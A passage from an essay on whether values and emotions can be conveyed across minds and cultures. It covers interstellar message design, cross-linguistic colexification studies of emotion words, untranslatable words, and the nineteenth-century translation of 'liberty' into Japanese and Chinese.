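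Biology gives the points a definite meaning, because evolutionary costs and benefits are measured in numbers of descendants. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when r × B > C, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is ½, so a gene for help that costs 1 and gives 3 tends to spread, since 1.5 is greater than 1. Any evolved species might recognise this rule, but biologists also apply it to bacteria, which presumably don't care about their relatives. Astrophysical analogies have a similar weakness, because a star that loses matter to another isn't being generous.

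In the interview, Vakoch also suggested sending "icons", signals that resemble what they represent. A transmitter could represent formaldehyde by imitating the radio frequencies the molecule emits. A signal could also imitate an exchange of help, which is a sequence of events, but it is hard to think of one that would resemble caring about the person one helps.

Vakoch didn't want to claim that humans are always altruistic, which he said would be a lie. He also worried that extraterrestrials might become suspicious if we kept mentioning altruism. But to suspect us, they would need to understand a good deal about boasting and deceit.

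### Sceptics and their critics

Vakoch (2014), in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, a collection he edited for NASA, summarises a reply by the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley to enthusiasts who compare a message from space to the Greek learning that medieval Europe recovered through Islamic scholars. Finney and Bentley add the less encouraging cases of Egyptian and Maya hieroglyphs. Scholars deciphered the Egyptian script with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same text in Greek, but nobody can count on having such an aid for an extraterrestrial language. The Maya case is a reason for caution about starting from numbers. Scholars understood Maya numbers and much of the calendar by about 1900, but could read most of the other signs only decades later, with the help of living Mayan languages.

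Unlike Maya scribes, the designers of these messages are writing for foreigners. Freitas explains the principle of anticryptography, under which a sender should make a message as easy to decode as possible, with simple coding and plenty of repetition. This helps with decoding, but it doesn't supply shared experience. The scholars who read the Maya inscriptions already knew about kings, wars and births. Similarly, computers can match words between two human languages without a dictionary, but the speakers of those languages lead broadly similar lives.

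A more basic worry is that the two sides' concepts may not match. Lemarchand (2006), in *Counting on Beauty*, gives the example of "mass", which means different things in Newton's physics and in Einstein's. Freitas goes further and argues from Gödel's theorem that alien mathematics must differ somewhat from ours. This doesn't follow, because the theorem says that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, which would be as true for aliens as for us. His better argument is that intelligent dolphins might turn a radio picture into sound and find no pattern in it.

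Lemarchand replies that a message doesn't have to suit every possible mind. Only beings that can build radio or laser equipment will receive it, and their ways of thinking should be close enough to ours for communication. The argument is fairly strong for arithmetic and for cause and effect. For freedom and joy, it supports only what Minsky's definition of intelligence did, which is that the builders must have goals and meet obstacles, and they could do both without enjoying anything.

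### How to test a message

Nobody has tested any of these messages on a non-human reader. Latronico writes that no message in Lincos has ever been sent. A web entry, Attention Deficit Disorder Prosthetic Memory Program's *Lincos*, suggests that the Canadian astrophysicists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas used the language in 1999, but the entry is a weak source.

Human readers can show whether a code is readable, but they are poor subjects for testing whether a message conveys values, because anyone who works out that *Ben* expresses approval already knew what approval was. An artificial system that had never learned from human text would be a better subject. Researchers could train it on half of Freudenthal's dialogues and have it predict Ha's verdicts in the other half. If it succeeded, it would have learned which answers Ha accepts. To find out whether it had learned anything more about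 good and bad, researchers would need new scenes in which a character says something true, clear and relevant but cruel.

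## Emotion words compared across 2,474 languages

Wierzbicka's method is slow, so her comparisons of emotion words usually cover only a few languages. A cruder method can cover thousands. It relies on colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. Russian speakers use *ruka* for both "hand" and "arm", for example, and English speakers use "funny" for both "humorous" and "odd".

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to emotions. The Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while *dard* in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both grief and anxiety. A dictionary could translate both words as "grief", but the overlaps suggest that Persian speakers see grief as closer to regret and Dargwa speakers see it as closer to anxiety.

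The inference assumes that people usually give two concepts the same word because they find them similar. The researchers defend this assumption in Behavioral Scientist's *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, and it works well for many ordinary words. According to Scientific American's *Emotional Words Such as “Love” Mean Different Things in Different Languages*, languages are more likely to have one word for sea and water than for sun and water. But things can be similar in many ways, including shape. *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* (Tjuka, Forkel and List, 2024) mentions that speakers of Manep, a Nuclear Trans New Guinea language, use *kumu* for both the head and the knee because of their shape. Manep speakers can presumably tell the two apart, so a shared word is evidence that people associate two concepts, but much weaker evidence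 that they don't distinguish them.

### From word lists to networks

Jackson and colleagues took their data from CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, which combines dictionaries and word lists. Their sample covers 2,474 spoken languages, about a third of the world's total, from 20 families. Languages in a family share a common ancestor, as English and Hindi do in the Indo-European family. Of the 2,439 concepts in the sample, 24 concern emotion. These include joy, love, hope, grief, fear and anger, as well as a few broader concepts such as "want" and "bad".

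For each language family, the researchers built a network in which a line joins two concepts if some languages use one word for both. The more languages do so, the stronger the line. If twelve languages in a family had one word for love and pity, and three had one word for love and joy, the line between love and pity would be four times as strong as the one between love and joy.

A program then sorts the concepts into communities, groups with more connections inside the group than to concepts outside it. It can do this by simulating a walker who starts at one concept and follows lines at random, choosing strong lines more often. After a few steps, the walker will probably still be in its starting community. Because the walk takes several steps, the method also counts indirect connections, so two concepts can belong to the same community even if no language has a single word for both.

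### Measuring agreement between families

To compare the communities in two families, Jackson and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts the pairs of concepts that both families put in the same community and corrects for the number that would match by chance:

ARI = (S − E) ÷ (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both families group together. If the first family groups A pairs together and the second groups B, out of N possible pairs, then E = A × B ÷ N is the number of matches expected by chance. M is the average of A and B, which is what S would be if the two groupings were identical. Identical groupings score 1, groupings that match as often as expected by chance score 0, and groupings that match less often than that have negative scores.

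Six emotion words make 15 pairs. Suppose one language family groups joy, love and hope together, and fear, anger and grief together, which puts 3 pairs in each group and 6 in total. A second family differs only in grouping love with the unpleasant feelings. It has 1 pair in the group of joy and hope and 6 in the group of love, fear, anger and grief, for a total of 7. Both families group joy with hope, and fear, anger and grief with one another, so they share 4 pairs. E is 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 and M is (6 + 7) ÷ 2 = 6.5. Moving one word therefore lowers the ARI from 1, the score for identical groupings, to (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32.

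The score can be negative even when neither family groups pleasant feelings with unpleasant ones. Suppose one family groups joy with love and fear with anger, leaving hope and grief on their own. Another groups love with hope and anger with grief, leaving joy and fear on their own. No pair is together in both families, so S is 0 and the ARI is about −0.15.

### Variable concepts, shared dimensions

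The emotion communities of different language families had an average ARI of 0.09, compared with 0.35 for colours. In a stricter sample, the averages were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Jackson told Popular Science, in *Emotions may be universal, but they aren’t easy to translate*, that "however universal color is, emotion is significantly less universal". The size of the difference is uncertain, because the colour score was nearly four times the emotion score in the full sample but less than twice the emotion score in the stricter one.

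The meaning of words for love varied a good deal between language families. In Indo-European languages it was close to wanting and liking, but in Austronesian languages, such as Tagalog and Maori, and in the Tacanan languages of South America it was close to pity and grief. A parent with a sick child may feel love, pity and grief at once, and a word for all three might express tenderness towards someone in need, which English speakers would also recognise as a kind of love.

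Hope was close to wanting and surprise in the Tai-Kadai languages, a family that includes Thai. In Austronesian languages, surprise was close to fear. In *The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019), Jackson asks readers to imagine how speakers of these languages would react to people jumping out from behind the furniture and shouting "surprise!"

Joy seems to have been more stable. Words for joy were unlikely to be grouped with words for regret, and both magazines mention love as the exception, because Austronesian languages group it with pity. This finding concerns only the boundary between joy and unpleasant feelings, so it gives no reason to think that every language family separates joy from happiness, merriment or love in the same way.

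The researchers also looked for what the families had in common. About 200 online participants had rated emotion concepts on six dimensions, and the researchers tested which ratings best predicted whether two concepts were in the same community. According to Concepticon's *Concept list Jackson 2019 24*, the ratings cover 20 of the 24 concepts. Valence and activation predicted the communities far better than the other four dimensions, which were dominance, certainty, sociality and whether a feeling makes people approach something or avoid it.

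Jackson thinks both sides of the debate about universal emotions have some merit. The two results are compatible, much as in the second example above, where both families separate pleasant from unpleasant feelings but divide each kind differently.

The result gives joy only a very thin core of meaning, since valence and activation alone don't distinguish joy from excitement. Even the meaning shared by *happiness*, *bonheur* and *sčast'e* is richer, because it includes the thought that something good is happening. Colexification data can't show whether that thought is universal, since they contain no information about what makes people feel joy.

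### Is the disagreement real?

An ARI close to zero might mean that people understand emotions differently, or only that the data are poor. The comparison with colours makes the second explanation less likely. Colour words come from similar word lists, so if ordinary mistakes in the lists explained the result, colours should have scored just as low. Jackson and colleagues also found that language families spoken closer together had more similar networks, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

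These answers are less convincing if the mistakes are more common for emotions or affect a whole region in the same way. In *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, a commentary published with the study, Majid suggests that both may be true. Much of what linguists know about small languages comes from word lists, which they often collect using a language spoken across the region. Suppose that a linguist in South America asks for the local equivalent of Spanish *pena*, which can mean either grief or pity. If the linguist enters the answer under both, the list will show a colexification that may exist only in Spanish. Other linguists in the area may do the same, which would make its languages look more alike than they are. Such mistakes may be more common for emotion words because linguists can't check them by pointing at an example, as they can with a word for red.

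Similarity between neighbours also has several possible explanations even if the lists are accurate. Majid mentions borrowing, as when English speakers adopted German *Schadenfreude*, and inheritance from a common ancestor, as with English *rue* and German *Reue*. Inheritance better explains similarities within a language family than between families, for which linguists haven't established a common ancestor. Borrowing, similar ways of life and shared habits of description remain plausible explanations for the geographical pattern.

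### Missing words and accidental matches

Many of the lists are also short. In *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025) examined CLICS 3, the version released in 2020, soon after the emotion study. CLICS 3 contained 3,156 language varieties, a term that includes dialects, but only 1,674 had words listed for at least 250 concepts. The average concept had a word listed in 624 of 2,280 languages, or about 27%. The data can show that a language uses the same word for love and pity only if its list includes both concepts. The emotion study used data from the same project, so it probably had similar gaps.

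Gaps in the lists tend to lower the agreement between families, because a family may appear to lack a connection that nobody has recorded. In the stricter sample, the score for emotions more than doubled, to 0.22, while the score for colours rose by less than a fifth, as one would expect if poor data had affected emotions more than colours. A score of 0.22 still leaves plenty of disagreement between families.

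Some colexifications are accidents. English uses "ear" for both the organ and the part of a corn plant, but only because two different words came to sound alike. To filter out such cases, researchers who use CLICS often ignore any colexification found in fewer than three languages or three families. This works for studying what languages have in common, but it is less suitable for studying how families differ, because it would also remove a real pattern that exists in only one family.

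The accident may also have happened only once, in an ancestor of many modern languages. In most Austronesian languages, for instance, the word for "hand", usually *lima* or *nima*, also means "five". These languages inherited the word, so they provide one piece of evidence rather than dozens. The 2024 study by Tjuka and colleagues counts such related words once, whereas earlier studies counted every language.

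In *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) tested whether concepts share words by accident often enough to obscure similarities of meaning. They hid a quarter of the English ratings for how pleasant, arousing and dominant words are, and estimated each hidden rating from the ratings of concepts that share a word with the rated concept in other languages. The estimates based on CLICS 3 correlated at about 0.65 with the real ratings for pleasantness. For arousal, the correlation was 0.43 with one set of ratings and 0.62 with another. Networks with random connections gave correlations of around zero. Most shared words therefore seem to carry information about feeling, even when the concepts are not emotions.

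### The English list and its raters

A different problem is that the six dimension ratings came from a couple of hundred people online, who don't represent humanity as a whole. For valence, this matters less than it seems to. Di Natale and colleagues found that much larger sets of ratings, mostly by English speakers, predicted connections in a database of more than 2,000 languages. That would be hard to explain if only English speakers organised feelings by how pleasant they are. A smaller comparison of texts in English, Polish and French, *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), also found that valence was largely shared.

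It is harder to conclude that valence and activation matter more than other dimensions, because people may find some dimensions easier to rate consistently. In one of the sets of ratings that Di Natale and colleagues used, two random halves of the raters agreed more about valence (0.91) than about arousal (0.69) or dominance (0.77). A dimension with noisy ratings will predict communities badly even if it is important. Sociality or certainty might predict communities better with more careful ratings.

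Languages that share the scale of valence can also put the same concept at different points on it. English speakers rated "proud" at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most pleasant. Using translations from 166 languages, Di Natale and colleagues estimated its valence at 0.22, because words for "proud" in other languages often also mean "arrogant" or "pretentious". In the emotion study, Austronesian languages likewise grouped anger with pride, hate and badness. A pupil who learned about pride only from English speakers could get even its valence wrong. This evidence doesn't show a similar problem for joy.

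In an interview with Khan for *What is love, actually?* (2019), Wierzbicka praised the study's range but repeated her objection to English categories such as sadness and grief. Majid makes a similar point about the Persian word *ænduh*. If a language has one word for everything from green to blue, it seems odd to say that its speakers have two concepts with the same name. Persian speakers may likewise have a single concept that English speakers divide into grief and regret.

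This is the same problem as the dispute over *kulini*, the Pitjantjatjara verb for thinking and listening, and colexification data alone can't settle it. A list with one word per concept also leaves out much of the detail. *EVOKE* (2026), a database of Korean and English emotion words, records that Korean *pukkŭrŏpta* can mean either "shy" or "shameful", and that an emotion word in one language often has several translations in the other.

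Wierzbicka's objection affects joy in particular because the list of 24 concepts separates joy from "happy" and "merry". A language with a single word for all three would appear to connect three concepts, although its speakers might never have thought of them as different. The objection doesn't undermine the result about valence, because speakers would still be avoiding words that cover both joy and regret, whatever concepts they have.

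*Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* partly supports her choice of basic concepts. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) found that the emotion concepts with the most important connections were GOOD, WANT, BAD and LOVE, the first three of which are semantic primes. But a concept may have many connections because its word is vague, or because nearly every word list includes it. The result also supports Olesya Khanina's observation that words for wanting often have other meanings.

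### Repeating the comparison

Tjuka and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 62 emotion concepts, 22 colours and 36 body parts in 1,028 language varieties from 20 families. The average ARI was 0.16 for emotions, 0.14 for colours and 0.30 for body parts. Emotions and colours did not differ significantly, so the replication did not confirm that emotion words vary more than colour words.

Most of the change was in the score for colours, which had been 0.35 in the original study. Tjuka and colleagues suggest that their additional colours may have added variation. The new score for emotions is between the original study's two figures. Agreement about emotions therefore seems low but better than chance, whereas the contrast with colours depends on which colours researchers include. The replication has weaknesses too, because some networks had few connections and some language families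 were small. For example, it included only ten Austronesian varieties, although the original study's most striking findings about love and surprise concern that family.

The scores also depend heavily on the type of text. *Patterns of Persistence and Diffusibility across the World's Languages* (Chen and Bjerva, 2024) used Bible translations in more than 1,300 languages. It compared the five language families with the most languages, using 23 emotion concepts from Jackson and colleagues.

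| Study | Data | Emotions | Colours | Body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, full sample | Word lists, 24 emotion concepts | 0.09 | 0.35 | Not tested |
| Jackson and colleagues, stricter sample | Word lists, 24 emotion concepts | 0.22 | 0.41 | Not tested |
| Tjuka and colleagues (2024) | Word lists, 62 emotion concepts | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Chen and Bjerva | Bible translations, 23 emotion concepts | Above 0.5 | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

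The last row doesn't establish that languages agree about emotions, because the translators all translated the same book, which may have led them to make the same distinctions. Even a random set of words from the Bible scored above 0.5. The networks also include every concept connected to an emotion, so the scores measure something slightly different. But the Bible data have an advantage over word lists because they show how translators used words in context and how often.

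Chen and Bjerva mainly asked whether colexifications pass from parent languages to their descendants or spread between neighbours. Overall, inheritance explained the patterns much better than contact did. Emotion colexifications followed the family tree less closely than those of the 40 most stable basic words, but more closely than those of other basic vocabulary, which showed slightly less influence from neighbours. The effects were small, but they suggest that a language's way of grouping emotions can last a long time. This fits the view that such groupings are parochial, since a grouping can persist within one language family without being natural to speakers outside it.

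In 2025, after the emotion study, Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues introduced version 4 of CLICS, which draws on 94 collections of word lists instead of 30 and covers 249 language families instead of 200. It distinguishes between a language that has separate words for two concepts and one whose list lacks a word for either. It also corrects how version 3 handled broad words such as Vietnamese *xanh*, which means both "blue" and "green". Version 3 treated "blue or green" as a single concept and so missed the colexification. Corrections like this could raise or lower the score for colours.

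*CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application* (Tjuka, Forkel and List, 2026) announced a website where anyone can browse the new data. Nobody appears to have repeated the emotion comparison with version 4 yet.

### Words for being free

Freedom is not among the 24 concepts, because it isn't an emotion, and there seems to be no comparable study of it. *Concept FREE*, in version 3 of CLICS, defines the concept as "able to act at will" but lists no colexifications. This may only mean that few word lists include the concept. It doesn't show that words for "free" have the same meaning everywhere.

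The table shows the most frequent colexifications of four related concepts, with counts from the CLICS database. *Concept LET GO OR SET FREE* and *Concept SLAVE* come from version 4, while *Concept ESCAPE* and *Concept FREEMAN* come from version 3.

| Concept | Colexified with |
|---|---|
| LET GO OR SET FREE | SEND (26), UNTIE (24), ALLOW OR PERMIT (16), DROP (15), PUT (12), LEAVE (11), ACQUIT (10) |
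| ESCAPE | FLEE (48), RUN (10) |
| SLAVE | SERVANT (44), PRISONER (11) |
| FREEMAN | MAN (4) |

The words for setting free connect physical release, such as untying, with permission and acquittal. A rope, a prohibition and a criminal charge are physically very different, but each can stop someone from doing what they want. These connections give some support to the idea that freedom has a core based on wants and obstacles. However, the database's concept combines setting a person free with letting go of something, so some of the connections, such as the one with dropping, may have nothing to do with freedom. The entry also lists single matches with the moon, an egg and trousers, which show that accidental matches get into the data.

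The words for "slave" fit the prediction that languages treat captivity and slavery alike, though history also offers an explanation, since captors often enslaved their prisoners. Words for "slave" are more often connected with words for "servant", and a servant may be free to leave. Where a language has one word for both, that word doesn't distinguish an owned worker from a paid one, though speakers may still know the difference.

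## Words without translations, and how freedom was translated into Japanese and Chinese

A language with no word for some feeling or value seems like a harder case than one with a single word for slaves and servants. Websites collect "untranslatable" words, and some readers take them as proof that other cultures have concepts an outsider can't share.

### What "untranslatable" can mean

People call a word untranslatable for any of three reasons:

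1. The other language has no single word for it.
2. The other language has no short phrase for it either, so a translator needs a whole paragraph.
3. No explanation in the other language, however long, conveys what it means.

A lexical gap, the lack of a single word for a concept, is common and usually harmless. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) mention in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* that even the English word "brother" has no direct equivalent in many languages. English had no word for *Schadenfreude* until its speakers borrowed the German one, but the phrase "joy at another's misfortune" explains it.

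Many translation problems have little to do with concepts. *Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into 13 types, grouped as linguistic, figurative and cultural, including puns, alliteration, idioms and polite verb forms. Only one type covers words that have no counterpart, such as Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. A translator can borrow the word, translate its parts literally ("over-table"), paraphrase it, offer several options, substitute something familiar to the reader, or add an explanation. When bilingual raters ranked English versions of Spanish and Japanese sentences, they liked added explanations best on average. But they already understood the originals, so they couldn't tell whether an explanation would have taught them anything.

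The Portuguese word *saudade*, a kind of longing, takes a paragraph to explain. Zuzanna Bułat Silva explains it in semantic primes in a chapter of Bromhead and Ye's *Meaning, Life and Culture* (2020). Someone who feels *saudade* thinks that something very good was happening some time before, isn't happening now, and can't happen any more. This is bad, and the person can't stop thinking about it, but also thinks that it is good to be able to remember it. Her last line is that it is good if someone can feel like this. The table compares *saudade* with three words that translators might use for it.

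| Word | What the person thinks about | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese *saudade* | Something very good in the past | For it to be happening now |
| Polish *tęsknota* | Someone who is very far away | To be with them now |
| Spanish *morriña* | A small place where the person did many things as a child | To be there now |
| Chinese *chou* | Something very bad that is happening to the person | To do something about it, without knowing what |

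The explication of *saudade* is probably wrong that people who feel it always think the good thing can never happen again, because Portuguese speakers talk of "killing" *saudade* by seeing the people they have missed. Speakers also disagree about the word. One told Shariatmadari, in *Why We Love Untranslatable Words*, that people can feel *saudade* only for what they have experienced, but Bułat Silva records the phrase "*saudades* of the future". Both problems are easy to describe in English, which suggests that the English paraphrase can be corrected.

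The critic Adam Gopnik made a similar point about the *Dictionary of Untranslatables*, a reference work on philosophical terms. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Adam Gopnik gets it*, he observes that its entries make the differences between such words perfectly clear in English. But the dictionary's editor, Barbara Cassin, uses "untranslatable" for words that people never stop retranslating, and "freedom" is one of them.

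### Could a concept resist all explanation?

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody could have good reason to believe that a completely untranslatable language exists. To recognise a stranger's noises as speech, an observer has to work out what some of them mean. If the stranger makes a certain noise whenever rain begins, it may mean "rain", provided the stranger notices the weather and usually tells the truth. If such guesses never worked, the observer would have no grounds for thinking that the noises were a language. If they usually worked, the observer and the stranger would agree about enough for the observer to describe their remaining differences.

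Davidson's argument concerns concepts we could recognise, and there may be others that we couldn't. Thomas Nagel made this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that nothing lay beyond their understanding. A pupil without human culture might be in the same position with joy, hearing the word often but never suspecting that it was missing anything.

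Davidson's argument is also weaker for single words than for whole languages, because one word might be impossible to paraphrase even if the rest of its language is easy to translate. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn pointed out that an outsider can still learn such a word as children do, from the way people use it. The learner then understands the word without being able to translate it.

### A list of 216 words for well-being

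Tim Lomas, who studies well-being, made the best-known academic collection of untranslatable words. *Towards a positive cross-cultural lexicography* (Lomas, 2016) describes a "quasi-systematic search" that found 216 terms. He sorted them into feelings, relationships and character using grounded theory, in which researchers draw their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. Lomas explained on the website Rorotoko that the list later grew to more than 1,000 words, many of them suggested by the public.

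Lomas thinks the words reveal cultural differences in how people understand well-being. In a later paper, *Experiential Cartography*, he compares language to a map of experience and suggests that cultures may differ in their experiences as well as their language. He also hopes English speakers will enrich their lives by learning the words. That hope is hard to reconcile with any strong claim that the words are untranslatable, because it assumes that an English speaker can learn them from English explanations.

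A more serious problem is that many popular explanations of such words are wrong. Shariatmadari checked several against dictionaries and native speakers. The Urdu word *goya* is said to mean the suspension of disbelief that good storytelling brings, but it means "as if" or "as though". Norwegian *utepils*, which is on Lomas's list, is said to mean sitting outside on a sunny day with a beer, but it is a noun meaning "outside-beer". *Age-otori*, supposedly Japanese for looking worse after a haircut, comes from an eleventh-century novel, and Japanese people today have to look it up. A psychologist who relies on short English glosses may therefore be studying what English speakers imagine these words mean.

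Even with perfect glosses, the list couldn't show how much cultures differ, because a search for untranslatable words finds only differences. A foreign word that meant exactly the same as "joy" would be left out. Having a word for something also doesn't prove that people care about it. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, whom Shariatmadari quotes, points out that English has single words for a scrum, a buttercup and an ogre, and that nobody could work out his priorities from them.

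### A feeling without a name

The American anthropologist and psychiatrist Robert Levy provided better evidence of how lacking a word affects people. He did fieldwork in the Society Islands in the early 1960s and reported in *Tahitians* (1973) that Tahitian had words for severe grief and lamentation but no clear terms for sadness, longing or loneliness. Some people who had lost a partner or relative looked sad to him, but they said they felt tired, heavy or troubled, and they might blame an illness or a spirit. Levy called sadness "hypocognised" in Tahiti, meaning that the culture gave people few ideas for thinking about it. By contrast, Tahitians had many words for anger.

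Levy inferred the sadness from people's faces and circumstances, so a sceptic could say that he had mistaken tiredness for a Western emotion. If he was right, people still felt sadness without a word for it, but lacking the word changed what they believed about its cause. A man who thinks he is ill, for example, may go to a healer when he needs company. A teacher could introduce the concept by pointing out that this particular heaviness comes when somebody leaves and lifts when they return. A learner that had never felt the heaviness would still learn when to expect it in other people.

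### Finding the gaps by computer

Jung and colleagues tried to detect lexical gaps automatically, using language models trained only on Korean and English. They put each emotion adjective into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent, then measured how similar the adjective's embedding was to that of the closest word in the other language. Words with good translations should have closer matches than words without them.

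They tested this on the EVOKE database, comparing 19 Korean and 27 English adjectives that had no single-word equivalent with 209 Korean and 235 English adjectives that did. They measured each language in 4,000 ways by varying the models and settings. Words without an equivalent tended to be further from their closest neighbours than words with one in 94% of these measurements for Korean and 97% for English.

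A classifier that combined the measurements found 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones. The English word it missed was "lovesick". But given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, it ranked the gap word as the likelier gap only 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. To score so low while finding nearly all the gaps, it must have wrongly flagged at least about 30 Korean and 50 English words, more than it flagged correctly. The method is therefore useful for giving bilingual experts a shorter list to check, as Jung and colleagues propose.

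The false alarms also mean that, by this measure, many words with a translation are no closer to their neighbours than words without one. That could be noise in the embeddings. It could also be because Korean and English divide up similar feelings differently, which would make having an equivalent a matter of degree.

### Liberty in Japanese

Freedom is a better test of explanation than any of these feelings, because nineteenth-century translators recorded their difficulties with it. After Japan opened to the West in the 1850s, its scholars needed a word for "liberty" and "freedom". *Inventing a Language* (Cho 2017) describes how they settled on *jiyū*, an old word from Chinese that meant doing as one's heart pleases and suggested wilfulness.

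The old word already had much of the meaning that European words for freedom share, since it described people who act as they want, but it did not express approval. A Japanese reader of the 1860s could easily have understood "liberty" as "selfishness", and would then have found praise of liberty perverse.

Fukuzawa Yukichi, a writer and educator, used *jiyū* and two similar words for freedom in *Seiyō jijō* (1866), his popular account of the West. He told readers that these words now meant that people could express their will without hesitation, though not by harming others for their own benefit, and no longer meant being selfish or dissolute. He also spelled out the English words "freedom" and "liberty" as *furīdomu* and *riberuchi*, and admitted that nobody had found a suitable translation. In a later volume, he listed eight expressions that Chinese translators had used and judged them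 all inaccurate.

Fukuzawa explained freedom through cases his readers knew. Under the old class system, birth largely determined what work a man did. Fukuzawa wrote that people should be able to achieve what they desired according to their ability, not their class, though he still insisted on respect for the government and the imperial court. The scholars Katō Hiroyuki and Tsuda Mamichi used a different word, *jizai*, in 1868. They treated freedom of thought, speech and writing as rights within the limits of the law.

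Nakamura Masanao's translation of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) appeared in 1872 as *Jiyū no ri*, "the principle of liberty". Nakamura told readers that this principle had not existed in Japan. According to Cho, he presented the book as an account of the limits of the government's power over individuals. But Mill had written about the power of society, and he feared the disapproval of neighbours as much as the police. Japanese did not yet have a settled word for "society", which may be why this part of Mill's argument was so hard to convey. A reader who learned about liberty from Nakamura's description would recognise that a censored newspaper was unfree, but might not recognise that a woman was unfree if she dared not say what she believed in front of her village.

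Some of the changes were deliberate. In *Personal Liberty and Public Good*, Howland finds that Mill's translators in Japan and China feared that individual liberty could undermine the public good, so they added moral values of their own, Christian in the Japanese version and Confucian in the Chinese one. He rejects the view that liberalism failed in the two countries because their leaders had too weak a grasp of modern ideas. The translators' fear supports him, since they must have understood individual liberty fairly well to see what it might threaten, even though they did not fully value it.

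### Liberty in Chinese

The Chinese word, *ziyou*, is written with the same two characters as *jiyū*. Jesuits in China were already translating the concept of freedom in the seventeenth century, according to Hu's article on missionaries, *道、咸年間來華傳教士與「自由」概念之傳入*. Lodovico Buglio, translating Thomas Aquinas, used *zizhu*, roughly "being one's own master", for freedom as the opposite of necessity. Another Jesuit may have used *ziyou* itself in the eighteenth century. These cases are earlier than the Japanese influence that scholars long believed had brought the use of *ziyou* for "liberty" to China. *Traveling Sages* (Murphy, 2010) describes how many Chinese reformers did trust Japanese translations of Western terms.

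Hu doubts that these translations had much to do with the political concept of the late nineteenth century, which came mainly from Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Spencer. This seems right, because Buglio was writing about free will. A prisoner has as much free will as his guard, so a reader who knew the word only from theology could not have used it to describe the difference between them.

Yan Fu published his translation of *On Liberty* in 1903. Its Chinese title means roughly "On the boundary between the rights of the group and the rights of the self", which turns Mill's subject into a balance between two parties. Yan knew that *ziyou* suggested recklessness to Chinese readers. Fukuzawa had asked readers to give an old word a new meaning, but Yan claimed to be restoring the original one. He argued that *ziyou* had once meant only that nothing outside obstructs a person, and that the suggestion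 of recklessness was added later. He wrote the word with an unusual character to set his use apart.

Historians disagree about how much of Mill survived in Yan Fu's translation. Benjamin Schwartz argued in *In Search of Wealth and Power* (1964) that Yan valued liberty mainly because it would make the nation strong. Palladium's *Yan Fu's Lessons on the True Mission of Liberalism* (2021) similarly describes free speech in Yan's version as a means to state power. Mill also defended free speech partly by its effects, but he meant its effects on truth and the development of individuals. Max Ko-wu Huang gives Yan more credit for understanding Mill's ideal of individuality, but thinks he missed Mill's doubt that anyone can be sure of knowing the truth. Without that doubt, there is less reason to protect people the authorities believe are mistaken.

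Yan also explained liberty without tying it to national strength. In his later *Lectures on Politics*, he took a literal, neutral concept of liberty from the British historian John Seeley and extended it to security against tyranny, according to an article by Sha Li summarised in Warp, Weft, and Way's *Article of Interest the Idea of Liberty*. The description of a free person seems to have reached Chinese readers more easily than Mill's reasons for wanting people to be free.

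### Is freedom a Western value?

These difficulties might suggest that freedom is a Western concept. The Jamaican-born sociologist Orlando Patterson came close to saying so in *Freedom in the Making of Western Culture* (1991). He argues that freedom became a supreme value in ancient Greece and that most languages had no word for it before contact with the West.

Patterson traces the ideal of freedom to slavery. Slaves everywhere wanted to stop being slaves, but in most societies this didn't make freedom a public ideal. A released slave needed a family or patron for protection, and people who had never been slaves saw no reason to celebrate that. In Greece, slavery became so widespread that ordinary citizens began to define themselves by not being slaves. Patterson distinguishes three kinds of freedom. Personal freedom is doing as one wants without coercion, civic freedom is taking part in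 government, and "sovereignal" freedom is the power to do as one likes with other people.

There is good evidence of related ideas elsewhere. Sumerian rulers of the third millennium BC proclaimed *ama-gi*, literally "return to the mother", when they released people from debt bondage. The historian Anthony Reid, who edited *Asian Freedoms* (1998) with David Kelly, has written about *merdeka*, a Malay and Indonesian word that distinguished free people from slaves long before it became a slogan of independence. The Bugis people of Wajo, on the island of Sulawesi, had a saying that they were free and only custom was their master. In North America, the French Jesuit Jérôme Lalemant complained in the 1640s that he knew of no freer people than the Wendat, who would not submit to anyone's will.

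Patterson could accept most of this. *Ama-gi* shows that Sumerians recognised release from bondage, but not that they prized freedom above other things. Lalemant's complaint is a European's description of how the Wendat lived, not evidence that they had a general idea of freedom. Wajo is harder for Patterson to explain, because a whole people there took pride in being free and did not get the idea from Greece. His claim is more convincing as a history of how much the West came to value freedom than as an account of who could understand it. If slaves everywhere wanted release, as he says, they must have known how their condition differed from their masters'.

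### Learning a word by using it

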